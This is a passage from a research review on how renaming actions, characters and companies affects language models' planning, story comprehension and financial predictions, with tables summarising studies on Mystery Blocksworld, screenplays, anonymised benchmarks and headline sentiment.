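Meaningless names can be harder than misleading ones. The invented words "flixate" and "grample" gave a lower score than "attack" and "succumb". Random strings gave the highest score of all because QwQ-32B recognised the puzzle. Its reasoning named Blocksworld and translated the strings back into ordinary actions, using only about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other disguises. The researchers conclude that some version of the disguised puzzle was probably in the model's training data, and they found no sign that it recognised the puzzle in the other vocabularies. The random strings seem to have served as a cue that the puzzle was disguised.

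The token limit may explain some of the failures. The researchers stopped the model at 24,576 tokens, and it used about 16,000 on average with the "attack" vocabulary. Any puzzle that needed many more tokens than average would have counted as unsolved.

### Changes inside the model during reasoning

Kharlapenko and colleagues also examined QwQ-32B's activations to find out whether the model gradually gives a word like "attack" its new meaning. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the activations wherever the model had recently written the name of an action. They then subtracted the average for all four actions in the same vocabulary. For "attack", with r standing for the averaged activations, this gives

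c(attack) = r(attack) − ¼ [r(attack) + r(succumb) + r(overcome) + r(feast)].

This leaves what distinguishes "attack" from the other three actions. The researchers could then compare it with the result for "plant" or "illuminate", which also stand for picking up. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

As the model reasoned, its representations of words for the same action became more similar across vocabularies, while those for different actions grew apart. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model typically stopped examining single actions and began combining them into plans. The representations also came to resemble those of "pick up" and the other ordinary names in its reasoning about the puzzle without renamed actions.

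This convergence doesn't depend on training a model to reason. When the researchers fed QwQ-32B's written reasoning to its base model, the same pattern appeared, slightly more slowly. A base model can evidently adapt its representation of a word to a long text about it, but it doesn't produce such a text by itself.

Similar activations don't prove that the model has understood an action. Stacking and unstacking each involve two blocks, while picking up and putting down involve one, so words for the same action tend to appear in similar phrases. That alone might give the words similar activations.

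The researchers therefore tried steering. They collected the representations of each action and relation from late in successful attempts and mixed them into the model's activations early in its reasoning on 100 other puzzles:

new activation = ⅔ × current activation + ⅓ × late representation.

They rescaled the result to keep its overall size the same. If the late representations capture the puzzle better, supplying them early should help.

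The gains were small. Averaged over 14 vocabularies, the clearest were between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was 11 points, with the "attack" vocabulary, but this probably overstates the benefit because it comes from the best of several layers that the researchers tried. Representations averaged across all the vocabularies worked a little better than those from the same vocabulary, as one would expect if they capture the action rather than the word.

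The statistical evidence is weak. Of eight combinations of layer and representation, three were significant at the usual 5% level, and none would be after adjusting for eight tests. Some controls also gave unexpected results. Adding random numbers in the early layers raised accuracy, perhaps by blurring the words' usual meanings. In some later layers, giving each action the representation of a different action also raised accuracy, which the researchers can't fully explain.

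In the opposite experiment, subtracting the adapted representations from the model's activations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. Together, these results suggest that the adapted representations help the model solve the puzzle but account for only a small part of the gap between 96% and 33%.

### The same puzzles, renamed in stages

A disguised puzzle might be harder simply because it needs a longer plan. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) separated this structural difficulty from the loss of meaning. They defined it as the number of steps in the shortest plan, which a computer search can find and which doesn't depend on the names. They then replaced a growing share of the action and relation names in 40 Blocksworld puzzles with meaningless strings.

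| Names replaced | Puzzles solved by Qwen2.5-72B (of 40) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 67.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5 |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0 |

The shortest plans stayed the same, so structural difficulty can't explain the drop. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained badly written actions or actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. The estimates are rough because there were only 40 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for the original names and 26% to 55% for the fully renamed version.

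Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the names being harder to interpret. Copying errors could also contribute, because the checker rejects a plan if the model chooses the right action but misspells a string or goes back to an original name. The model, which dates from 2024, was also limited to 2,048 tokens of output, and QwQ-32B had barely begun to adapt its representations after that much text.

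Another result in the same paper shows why the ordinary and disguised puzzles need to match. When the researchers generated the two sets separately, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the disguised ones. They have no explanation for this, but with only 40 puzzles in each set, the disguised ones may have been easier by chance.

### Newer models and harder disguises

If the disguise mainly makes a puzzle more laborious, newer models that reason more should lose little accuracy. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld and 97.5% of a disguised logistics set, compared with 96.8% of ordinary logistics problems. However, the model may have learned the "attack" vocabulary and its key, which have been public for years.

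GPT-5.4 did far worse in the same study, scoring 33.3% on Mystery Blocksworld, 7.3% on disguised logistics and 49.3% on ordinary logistics. These scores are probably a poor measure of its ability. It averaged 28% over the study's four PlanBench tests, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so a setting such as the amount of reasoning likely caused the low scores. The scoring method may also have contributed, because another model judged each plan by comparing it with a reference plan, and a puzzle can have several correct plans.

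La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and correct its translation using error reports. A conventional planner then searched for a plan. This combination solved 100% of both disguised sets, so the model could accurately translate rules about attacking and craving even where it failed to plan with them itself.

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, found a similar split between understanding and planning. They tested two reasoning models from 2025 on Blocksworld and on two tasks in a small grid, walking to an object and fetching a key to unlock a door. They compared random English words, misleading names written by a small language model, and names the same small model invented after they trained it to make planning fail. The table shows the percentage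 of problems solved.

| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Misleading names | Names trained to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 56 | 55 | 33 |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92 | 44 | 72 | 40 |
| Walk to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97 | 94 | 57 | 29 |
| Walk to an object | o4-mini | 100 | 94 | 77 | 60 |
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83 | 73 | 63 | 14 |
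| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93 | 57 | 70 | 16 |

Misleading names hurt performance more than random words in some rows and less in others, so neither kind is harder in general. The last column shows a worst case, like the repeated search for damaging names in relation extraction. Ordinary renaming would rarely hurt performance as much.

The researchers then gave DeepSeek-R1 the trained names and asked it only to work out what each one meant. On the walking task, it recovered most of the meanings, including those in vocabularies that had made it fail. When the researchers rewrote the problems using its translations, it solved most of them. The stated rules were evidently enough for it to learn what the actions did. By contrast, GPT-4 had gained little in 2024 from being given a complete key to the names.

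This supports the view that unfamiliar names make planning harder, but that more reasoning can largely overcome the difficulty. Allowing retries also helped. When the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 that its plan had failed and allowed up to three attempts, its score on Blocksworld with the trained names rose from 33% to 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss on random strings, in tasks that were new, also supports this view.

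But a model doesn't always do the extra work. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than twice as much with the trained names as with the original ones. On the walking task it wrote almost a quarter less and corrected itself less often, and its score fell from 97% to 29%. Giving o4-mini the same three attempts on Blocksworld raised its score only from 40% to 44%. In such cases the usual meanings of the words still influence the plan, and may also keep the model from detecting that the problem needs longer reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results don't rule this out, because random strings make the difficulty obvious, whereas "plant" and "harvest" are familiar words.

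## Stories with renamed characters

A model can't recall the solution to a newly generated planning task, but it may have memorized a great deal about famous fiction. Its training text may include the script of a *Friends* episode, along with summaries, reviews and fan discussions. When a researcher asks who said a line, the model can infer the speaker from the conversation or recall the scene, and the characters' names are strong clues to the scene's source.

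Renaming the characters weakens these reminders, but it can also remove knowledge that a good reader would use. Someone who knows that Sheldon in *The Big Bang Theory* is competitive will understand more of his scenes than a newcomer. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) borrows a distinction from psychology between verbatim memory, which keeps the exact words, and gist memory, which keeps the general meaning. It argues that a model should use gist memory to understand a story rather than recite the script. Renaming can't fully separate the two, because a model that no longer recognises Sheldon may lose access to both.

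### Filling in a missing name

Chang, Cramer and colleagues introduced an early measure of such memory, the name-cloze test, in *Speak, Memory* (2023), a study of which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorized. They removed a character's name from a passage and asked the model to restore it. Given "____ pushed back the chair and stared at the rain," a reader who has never seen the book can only guess the name, so a model that often supplies the right one was probably trained on the passage or a close copy.

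A high score means that the model could answer some questions from memory. It doesn't show that the model uses memory when the text also contains the answer, so researchers compare original and renamed versions of a story.

In a related test, Jiang and Ferraro asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 to name the source of 200 excerpts, each about 312 words long, from 40 television series, films and novels. The models did well with the original names. Replacing English names with Chinese ones lowered their accuracy more than replacing them with other English names or placeholders did.

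The researchers treat this as a measure of verbatim memory, but names alone can be enough to identify a source. One excerpt mentions Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard, and anyone who has heard of *The Big Bang Theory* could identify it without remembering any of the dialogue.

### Six tasks about familiar characters

Jiang and Ferraro then gave the same three models six tasks about characters. The table shows the scores before and after renaming, averaged over three runs. The scores for speaker guessing, personality and the *Friends* questions are percentages of correct answers. Linking mentions and finding the criminal have F1 scores, as in the relation extraction tests. The summary score measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary.

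| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who is speaking | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find mentions of the criminal in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarise an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Link mentions of the same character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Choose a character's personality trait | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
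| Answer a question about *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

GPT-4o lost 46.2 points on speaker guessing, although the paper's abstract gives the largest drop as 45.2. On questions about *Friends* whose answers are phrases in the dialogue, no model lost more than 5.7 points.

In the *CSI* test, the researchers renamed only the main characters. Grissom and the other investigators received Chinese names, while a suspect such as Peter Berglund kept his own. Scores fell by 13.6 to 17.2 points, which is odd because the criminal's name usually stayed the same. Without the investigators' familiar names, a model may fail to identify the episode and so fail to recall who did it. It may also treat "Jingbo" as a suspect, whereas a viewer knows that Grissom is investigating the crime.

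The new names may also have given misleading clues about gender. According to the paper, the Chinese names kept each character's gender. But in its name map for *Friends*, Monica becomes Bojing and Joey becomes Cuixia, and an appendix labels this list "with gender swap". When GPT-4 described the renamed characters, it called Bojing "he" and Cuixia "she". If the main tests used this map, a model that linked "she" to Cuixia would have lost points for a reasonable guess. This could explain part of the loss on linking mentions.

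### Guessing a speaker after the name is gone

One excerpt in the speaker-guessing task comes from *The Big Bang Theory*. The model has to match four speakers, labelled P0 to P3, to Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard. The dialogue identifies two of them. P3 talks about "Penny and I" as a couple, and P0 calls him Leonard, so P3 is Leonard and P0 is Penny.

The other two speakers are also a couple. One of them is pleased to have won a comparison of the two couples' relationships and wants to challenge another couple. A fan will recognise this speaker as Sheldon, but nothing in the dialogue identifies him. If Sheldon and Amy are renamed Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang, a newcomer has only an even chance of guessing which speaker is which.

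With the original names, the task therefore mostly tests whether a model knows how famous characters talk or remembers who said what, but renaming makes it a test of whether the model can find the few clues in the text. Some speakers may leave no clues. Guessing among four candidates gives 25%, so the models' scores of about 30% suggest that they found few useful ones. Most of GPT-4o's 46-point drop probably occurs because the new names keep it from using what it knows or remembers about the characters, so the drop is weak evidence of how well the model tracks roles.

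Jiang and Ferraro tried to replace the missing knowledge with short character descriptions written by GPT-4, but this made no notable difference. The descriptions were thin, so the result doesn't show that the models can't use information about the characters. In the one for *Friends*, Chandler is witty and shows "insecurity and anxiety", while Ross is "insecure and somewhat neurotic". Such traits seldom identify who said a particular line. A better test would supply facts that appear in the dialogue, such as who is married to whom.

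The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the models. With the original names, the models scored about the same whether or not they were told to recall the speaker from memory. Telling them to rely on relationships, events and personality lowered scores by about 7 or 8 points. This is consistent with the models relying on memory by default, though telling them to avoid an easy method may lower scores in any case.

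The paper also reports that similar instructions partly restore performance after renaming, but in its own results the instructions lowered 15 of the 18 scores and raised only two.

Three graduate students checked whether the renamed questions were still fair by answering 100 multiple-choice questions, first with the original names and then with new ones. The main text reports that accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, but the appendix reports larger changes. Of the two students who had never watched the series, one gained 0.9 points and the other lost 2.7. The student who knew the series lost 7.2.

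Only one of the students was a fan, so this difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if knowing the series helps. The small changes for the other two are weaker evidence than they seem, because the students had already seen every question and could repeat their earlier answers. None of the three judged any question unsolvable after renaming. But the sample came from the whole benchmark, so it may have included few questions like the one about Sheldon and Amy.

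### Whole screenplays with new names

*STAGE* (2026) found much smaller effects with newer models and more text. Its 151 English and Chinese film screenplays average about 30,000 words, and its 5,010 questions each require evidence from more than one scene. One question is how a daughter goes from trying to calm a family crisis to breaking with her mother.

For the renamed version, the researchers removed the film's title and renamed prominent characters and some fictional places, organisations and objects. They made the same changes in the screenplay, the question and the reference answer. A search program gave each model up to eight passages from the screenplay. In a separate test, the models received only the question.

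| Model | With passages (%) | Change (95% interval) | Question only (%) | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5 → 61.2 | −1.3 (−2.75 to +0.15) | 18.9 → 16.9 | −2.0 (−5.30 to +1.30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.6 → 60.8 | −0.8 (−2.10 to +0.50) | 19.8 → 17.0 | −2.8 (−6.10 to +0.50) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2 → 61.8 | +0.6 (−0.90 to +2.10) | 19.5 → 16.4 | −3.1 (−6.55 to +0.35) |
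| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 → 61.4 | +0.6 (−0.85 to +2.05) | 11.2 → 9.8 | −1.4 (−4.20 to +1.40) |

Every interval includes zero, so no model's score clearly rose or fell. In the test with passages, the intervals are narrow enough to make a loss of more than about 3 points unlikely. In the question-only test, the intervals are wider and all four models scored slightly lower with new names, so a small effect of memory remains plausible.

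Removing the passages had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy by 42 to 52 points. Recall of the film from the question alone therefore can't explain most of the correct answers. The passages might still help a model recall a film when the question doesn't. For about one question in eight, the search found none of the scenes containing the evidence, so models could be expected to rely more on memory. Even on these questions, all four models scored slightly higher with the new names than with the originals.

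The renaming was incomplete. In *August: Osage County*, Barbara becomes Clara Ford, but Violet Weston becomes Vivian Weston, and the reference answer to the question about her daughter still uses another character's original name, Beverly. Even if every name were changed, the plot would stay the same, and a model may recognise a well-known film from its events, as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban when every name was a random string. Stable scores could therefore mean that the models read the passages or that they still recognised the film.

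Another task in *STAGE* is closer to role tracking. At several points in the screenplay, a model has to update a record of what a character wants, knows and has to deal with. In one version, it starts from a correct record of the previous point. In the other, it starts from its own earlier record, so its omissions can accumulate. With renamed characters, the same four models captured an average of 71.3% of the character's current state in the first version, up from 67.3%, and 61.8% in the second, down from 64.1%. The intervals for both changes include zero.

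The difference between the two versions grew from 3.3 points with the original names to 9.5 with the new ones, but the interval for even the larger difference just includes zero. If the effect is real, it would suggest that familiar names help a model keep a long record complete.

Renaming also slightly changed how the models played characters. On a scale from 1 to 5, their replies to single questions became 0.03 to 0.05 points less faithful to the character, but 0.01 to 0.06 points better at staying within what the character knew at that moment. A model playing a famous character may imitate the voice better but also reveal what happens later. The researchers call these results exploratory because they ran many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran.

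### Two characters who exchange names

Nayeem and colleagues swapped the names of two central characters in each of 20 films, throughout both the English subtitles and the reference texts. This is the same kind of swap as the one between Emily and Daniel, but it covers a whole film and conflicts directly with a model's memory of it.

The models wrote a short plot description, a longer synopsis and a one-sentence message for each film. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared these with the references and scored them from 1 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell by 0.48 points, from 3.67 to 3.18, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 0.35. These losses are moderate on a scale that spans four points. The intervals for the other three models' changes include zero.

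Sol's scores fell mostly on the texts that describe who did what. Its plot score fell from 4.70 to 3.80 and its synopsis score from 3.30 to 2.70, while its score for the film's message went from 3.00 to 3.05. A message such as "loyalty matters more than success" can be stated without names, so exchanging names should not affect it.

The researchers also measured how much the models already knew about the films by replacing the subtitles of 50 films with only the title and year. A value near zero in the middle column of the table means that a model wrote about as well without the subtitles.

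| Model | Title and year instead of subtitles | Names exchanged (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.07 | −0.48 (−0.82 to −0.17) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.02 | −0.35 (−0.57 to −0.15) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.04 | −0.20 (−0.45 to +0.03) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.22 | −0.12 (−0.30 to +0.07) |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.23 | −0.22 (−0.53 to +0.10) |

The models that wrote best from the film's title alone tended to have the largest drops in score when the characters' names were swapped. The prompt told them to use only the subtitles and not remembered plots, but a model that recognises the film may still give the characters their original roles. With only five models and 20 films, the pattern is only suggestive. Llama 4 Scout doesn't fit it well, and its scores were already low, so they also had less room to fall.

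Some of the confusion may come from the altered subtitles. If the two characters are a man and a woman, exchanging their names can leave words such as "he" or "sir" referring to the wrong person. Subtitles also don't show who is speaking, so a model has few other ways to tell the characters apart. Counting how often the models' texts restored the original roles would help identify the cause, because frequent restoration would suggest memory, while other mix-ups would suggest trouble following the altered text.

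### Veiled insults under new names

Kang and colleagues' questions about *Empresses in the Palace* depend on the characters' relationships. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within "a handful of days". Everyone present knows the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child isn't his. A model has to work out what the speaker means, or what a particular listener privately concludes.

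The table shows accuracy on the 508 questions with the original names, and the average over the two sets of new names.

| Model | Original names (%) | New names (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.17 | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.66 | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.22 | 32.48 | −3.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 58.27 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 63.39 | 64.07 | +0.69 |

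The losses of 3.5 to 3.8 points amount to 18 to 20 questions and may be partly due to chance. Qwen3.8-Max's loss amounts to about 50. It led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6 points with the original names, but the two models were level with new names, so its lead came from questions it could answer only when the characters had their usual names.

The last row shows the small model from the third row after training on expert commentary about the drama. Kang and colleagues turned the commentary into 338 worked examples. Each example gave the evidence in the scene, whether the speaker's words matched the emotion behind them, what each listener understood, and what the speaker intended. Further training rewarded correct answers.

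The training examples used the original cast, so the model could have learned facts about particular characters instead of how to read scenes. Its accuracy didn't fall when the names changed, which suggests that it didn't rely heavily on such facts. With new names, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 6 points higher than Qwen3.8-Max. The most likely reason is that the training rewarded attention to the scene, much as training on WinoGrande had made RoBERTa less sensitive to first names. The average accuracy doesn't show whether individual answers were equally stable.

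### When the answer should change

A reverse test for video question-answering models changes only the character's name in the question. The question is then about a different character, so the answer should usually change. The models changed their answers in only 4% to 31% of cases.

In the story about the novel, the answer to "What did Emily do on Monday?" is "lent a novel", and the answer to "What did Daniel do on Monday?" is "borrowed a novel". If a model replies "lent a novel" to both, it isn't using the name. It may be reporting the main event of the scene regardless of who took part. It may also be unable to match a name to a face, a recognition problem that doesn't arise in a written story. Not every answer should change with the name, since two characters sometimes do the same thing, but a 31% rate of change is still low if most answers should differ.

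Such a model could do very well on an ordinary renaming test, like the simple program that matched nearby words in news articles. If Emily becomes Sarah everywhere, it still correctly answers "lent a novel". A model that recognises a film from its plot and recalls the answer also gives the same answer when the names change.

Pairing the two tests therefore helps, because a model that ignores names usually fails the reverse test and one that depends on familiar names often fails the ordinary test. Accuracy matters in both, because a model can also change a right answer to a wrong one.

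### Reasons for the different results

The task explains more of the disagreement than the fame of the source does. *Friends* is one of the five series in Jiang and Ferraro's speaker-guessing task and the source of their question-answering task. GPT-4o lost 46.2 points on speaker guessing and 5.7 on question answering. The dialogue contains the answer to a question about what someone said, but it often doesn't contain enough information to identify a speaker whose name is unfamiliar.

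The amount of evidence probably matters for the same reason. *STAGE* supplied passages from a whole screenplay, and renaming had little effect on the answers. The questions about veiled insults came with only a scene and a list of characters, but understanding an insult can depend on rivalries from many earlier episodes. A model familiar with the drama can fill in those rivalries, which may be why Qwen3.8-Max lost nearly 10 points when the characters were renamed.

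Fame may still increase the effect. The *STAGE* films range from 1931 to 2023 and are unlikely to be equally well known, so the average could hide a large loss on a few famous films. Jiang and Ferraro chose popular, mostly Western works and acknowledge that this may have exaggerated their results.

Newer models don't have a consistent advantage. The three models with the largest drops on speaker guessing date from 2024. The four in *STAGE* date from 2025 and 2026 and lost less, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to the models. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, both recent and capable, lost the most on the court drama and the exchanged names. A model that has learned more about famous works can lose more when the names no longer fit. Giving old and new models the same questions about a famous script and an unpublished one, each with original and new names, would separate the effect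 of fame from that of model generation.

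## Placeholders in private and financial documents

Hospitals, law firms and banks often hide names in documents before giving them to a language model, to protect the people named. Financial researchers hide company names because they can't fairly test a model on predicting events that were in its training data. Both practices serve as large tests of how models handle placeholders. But hiding names in these documents can remove information needed for the right answer, so a fall in accuracy is harder to interpret than in a puzzle designed to keep the same answer after renaming.

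### Numbered labels on eleven benchmarks

Deußer and colleagues gave five models 6,210 items from eleven benchmarks, first as written and then with each name replaced by a numbered type label. The models are older and include GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024. A separate language model found and replaced the names, and the researchers put the real names back into the answers before scoring them. The table shows scores in percent for five of the benchmarks.

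| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B | Teuken-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (questions on retrieved documents) | 80 → 32 | 82 → 38 | 69 → 34 | 63 → 39 | 53 → 31 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 63 → 55 | 71 → 61 | 47 → 42 | 55 → 49 | 21 → 18 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 88 → 83 | 87 → 83 | 91 → 88 | 94 → 87 | 37 → 34 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 70 → 70 | 75 → 73 | 63 → 62 | 62 → 59 | 52 → 54 |
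| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 61 → 60 | 69 → 74 | 70 → 78 | 67 → 68 | 45 → 51 |

On the other six benchmarks, which include school science and translation, no score changed by more than 5 points. On TruthfulQA, four models gained between 1 and 8 points and GPT-4o mini lost 1 point, although the paper describes all five as holding steady or improving.

MuSR bears most directly on role tracking. Its items are long stories, such as murder mysteries, that mention about nine entities a total of 67 times. The models did about as well when numbered labels replaced the characters' names, so most of them could apparently follow PERSON-3 through a plot as well as they could follow a named suspect. However, they don't always follow named suspects very well, and gains and losses may cancel out in these averages.

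RGB also supplies the text a model needs, yet scores on it fell by 22 to 48 points. Deußer and colleagues conclude that these questions depend on precise information about entities. But RGB items also mention about 35 entities, most only once or twice, so a model has many more labels to keep apart than in MuSR and less text about each. The renaming tool's mistakes matter more too. It finds about 91% of names, which would leave around three of the 35 unchanged. If it misses "Berlin" in the question but changes it to LOC-4 in the documents, the model can't match the two. The scores don't show how much each of these problems contributed to the drop.

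The researchers also report that more capable models lose more. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average, and Teuken-7B, the weakest model, lost 2.3. More than half of Qwen's loss comes from the RGB benchmark, and without it the average loss is 3.2 points. Weak models also start with lower scores, so they have fewer points to lose. Teuken scored zero on the school science questions with or without the names, probably because it had trouble with the answer format rather than because it resists renaming.

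### Two cities under five treatments

The kind of placeholder can matter more than the loss of the name. Suppose a document states that an archive moved from London to Berlin, and a model is asked where the archive is now.

| Treatment | Sentence | Can a reader answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered labels | The archive moved from LOC-1 to LOC-2 | Yes, LOC-2 |
| Random strings | The archive moved from Xj92Lp to Qm47Tz | Yes, Qm47Tz |
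| Partial masking | The archive moved from Lo\*\*\*\* to Be\*\*\*\* | Yes, Be\*\*\*\* |
| Broad categories | The archive moved from [CITY] to [CITY] | No |
| Redaction | The archive moved from [REDACTED] to [REDACTED] | No |

As in the redacted story about the novel, redaction and broad categories leave readers unable to tell which city was the origin and which the destination. Partial masking can accidentally do the same, because an archive that moved from Berlin to Bergen would appear to move from Be\*\*\*\* to Be\*\*\*\*.

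Deußer and colleagues compared the five treatments only on GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, the model scored 70% with numbered labels, 58% with broad categories and 52% with redaction. They report its score with the original names as 70% in one place and 73% in another. Random strings and partial masking did about as well as numbered labels or slightly worse, with one exception. Partial masking caused a large drop on RGB, where names that look alike after masking are more likely to occur together.

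Redaction lowers scores partly because of how answers are graded. If the model answers "[REDACTED]", nobody can restore the original name, so the answer counts as wrong even when the model identified the right person. This makes redaction a poor test of how well a model reads.

Adding a notice about the anonymisation before the same three benchmarks hardly changed GPT-4o mini's scores. In both a short and a long version, the researchers warned the model that some details might be missing and asked it to answer as well as it could. Neither version explained the labels, for example by stating that LOC-1 always means the same place. Clearer instructions might therefore help, although they couldn't restore facts that the labels had removed.

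### Questions about the Earth and the Sun

Some points are lost because the renaming tool hides names needed to answer the question. One school science question asks when a solar eclipse occurs, and the correct option is that the Moon blocks the Earth from the Sun. The tool treated the Earth and the Sun as private locations, so the correct option became "the Moon blocks LOC-1 from LOC-2" and a wrong one became "LOC-1's shadow falls on LOC-2". The model had answered correctly with the original names, but it chose that wrong option after the renaming.

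A careful reader could still answer this question, because "solar" and "Moon" were not replaced and only one option has the Moon blocking anything. But the question asked for a fact about two particular bodies while hiding which bodies they were. It didn't describe an event with participants to follow, so the error doesn't show whether the model can keep track of who did what.

In another case, the tool removed the information needed to answer an economics question. In the original question, a euro cost $1.36 yesterday and costs $1.40 today, and the model has to say what has happened to the currencies. The tool replaced both prices with numbered labels, so the text no longer showed which was higher. The model guessed that the euro had fallen.

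The gains can be just as misleading. In a medical question, the tool replaced three of the four answer options with product labels. The model switched from option D to option A and received a point, although the paper lists C as the correct answer. In a question about a probe on Mars, the model chose D both times, but the scoring program accepted the letter alone and rejected it when the text of the option followed. A gain or loss of a few points on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about the effect of names.

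### Headlines about "Blahblahblah"

Finance researchers often test a model on old news to see whether its advice would have made money, but the model's training data may already include what happened next. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, distinguish two ways this can distort a test.

Their example is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. A model might label it bad because its training data included reports that those earnings were poor. This is look-ahead bias, the use of information about what happened to the company just after the news. Or the model might label the headline good because Google generally did well in 2019. This is distraction, in which general knowledge of a company affects how the model interprets a text about it.

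Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price, then replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. A program also replaced the names of up to 20 well-known products for each company, since a headline like "Blahblahblah announces release of new iPhone" would still identify the company. They simulated an investor who bought shares after good news, bet on a fall after bad news, and held each position for about a day.

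The effect of the name on this investor's profit has two parts:

profit with names − profit without names = look-ahead + distraction.

A model's memory of what the price did next can only raise the profit. If the profit is higher when names are removed from the headlines, distraction by the names must have lowered it by more than memory raised it.

That was the result for headlines from 2015 to September 2021, the period GPT-3.5's training covered. The table gives average daily profits in basis points (hundredths of a percent), before trading costs.

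| Headlines | With names | With "Blahblahblah" | Chance of a gap this large if names had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 1.7% |
| Collected from the web, training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 6.6% |
| Thomson Reuters, later | 6.07 | 12.23 | 6.4% |
| Collected from the web, later | 16.32 | 11.09 | 23% |

In the first row, distraction lowered returns by at least 3.10 basis points a day. The paper's text gives this gap as 4.37, but that is the difference between the standard deviations. The evidence is weaker in the other rows, and in the last one the names may have helped. Glasserman and Lin suggest that distraction is worse for large companies, which a model has read more about, and the Thomson Reuters headlines cover only large companies.

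GPT-3.5 was also too ready to take a position when it knew the company. For headlines collected from the web during the training period, the average loss was 242 basis points when it misjudged the original but was neutral about the version without a name. The average loss was 97 basis points when it misjudged the version without a name but was neutral about the original.

One of their examples directly involves the roles of buyer and target. Given the headline "Pfizer to buy Allergan in 160 billion deal", GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan because of debt and the difficulty of combining the companies, which are normally the buyer's problems. It described Allergan's position better when "Blahblahblah" replaced the company's name. It then called the news good, and the shares did rise by 6%. The deal collapsed six months later. When it saw the real name, GPT-3.5 may have confused the buyer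 with the company being bought, or it may have remembered the collapse and given a poor reason for its pessimism.

Look-ahead bias may still be common. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use the probabilities a model gives to the first token of its answer to estimate how likely it is that the model has memorised an outcome. ABFER's *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides about their work, reports that where this estimate was one standard deviation higher, the relationship between a model's reading of the news and share returns was about 32% stronger. After the end of the model's training data, the estimate made no significant difference, as expected if it measures memory.

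Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to separate memory of outcomes from a standing opinion of a company. They ask a model whether a share went up or down after each of twelve dates. If p is the probability it gives to "up", its uncertainty is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is undecided. A model that simply admires a company might give p = 0.9 on every date, so H would stay at 0.47. If H swings from date to date, the model more likely remembers particular outcomes. The method can miss some memories, though. A model that remembered all twelve outcomes perfectly would be equally certain every time, and would look as if it merely held an opinion.

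### Information lost from earnings calls

Masking names and numbers to remove a distraction can also remove information that a good analyst would use. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company with an annual income of $10 million, which would be very bad for Apple but very good for a company that had never made a profit. After anonymization, the text reads "FIRM_1's annual income is NUMBER_1", which could describe either company.

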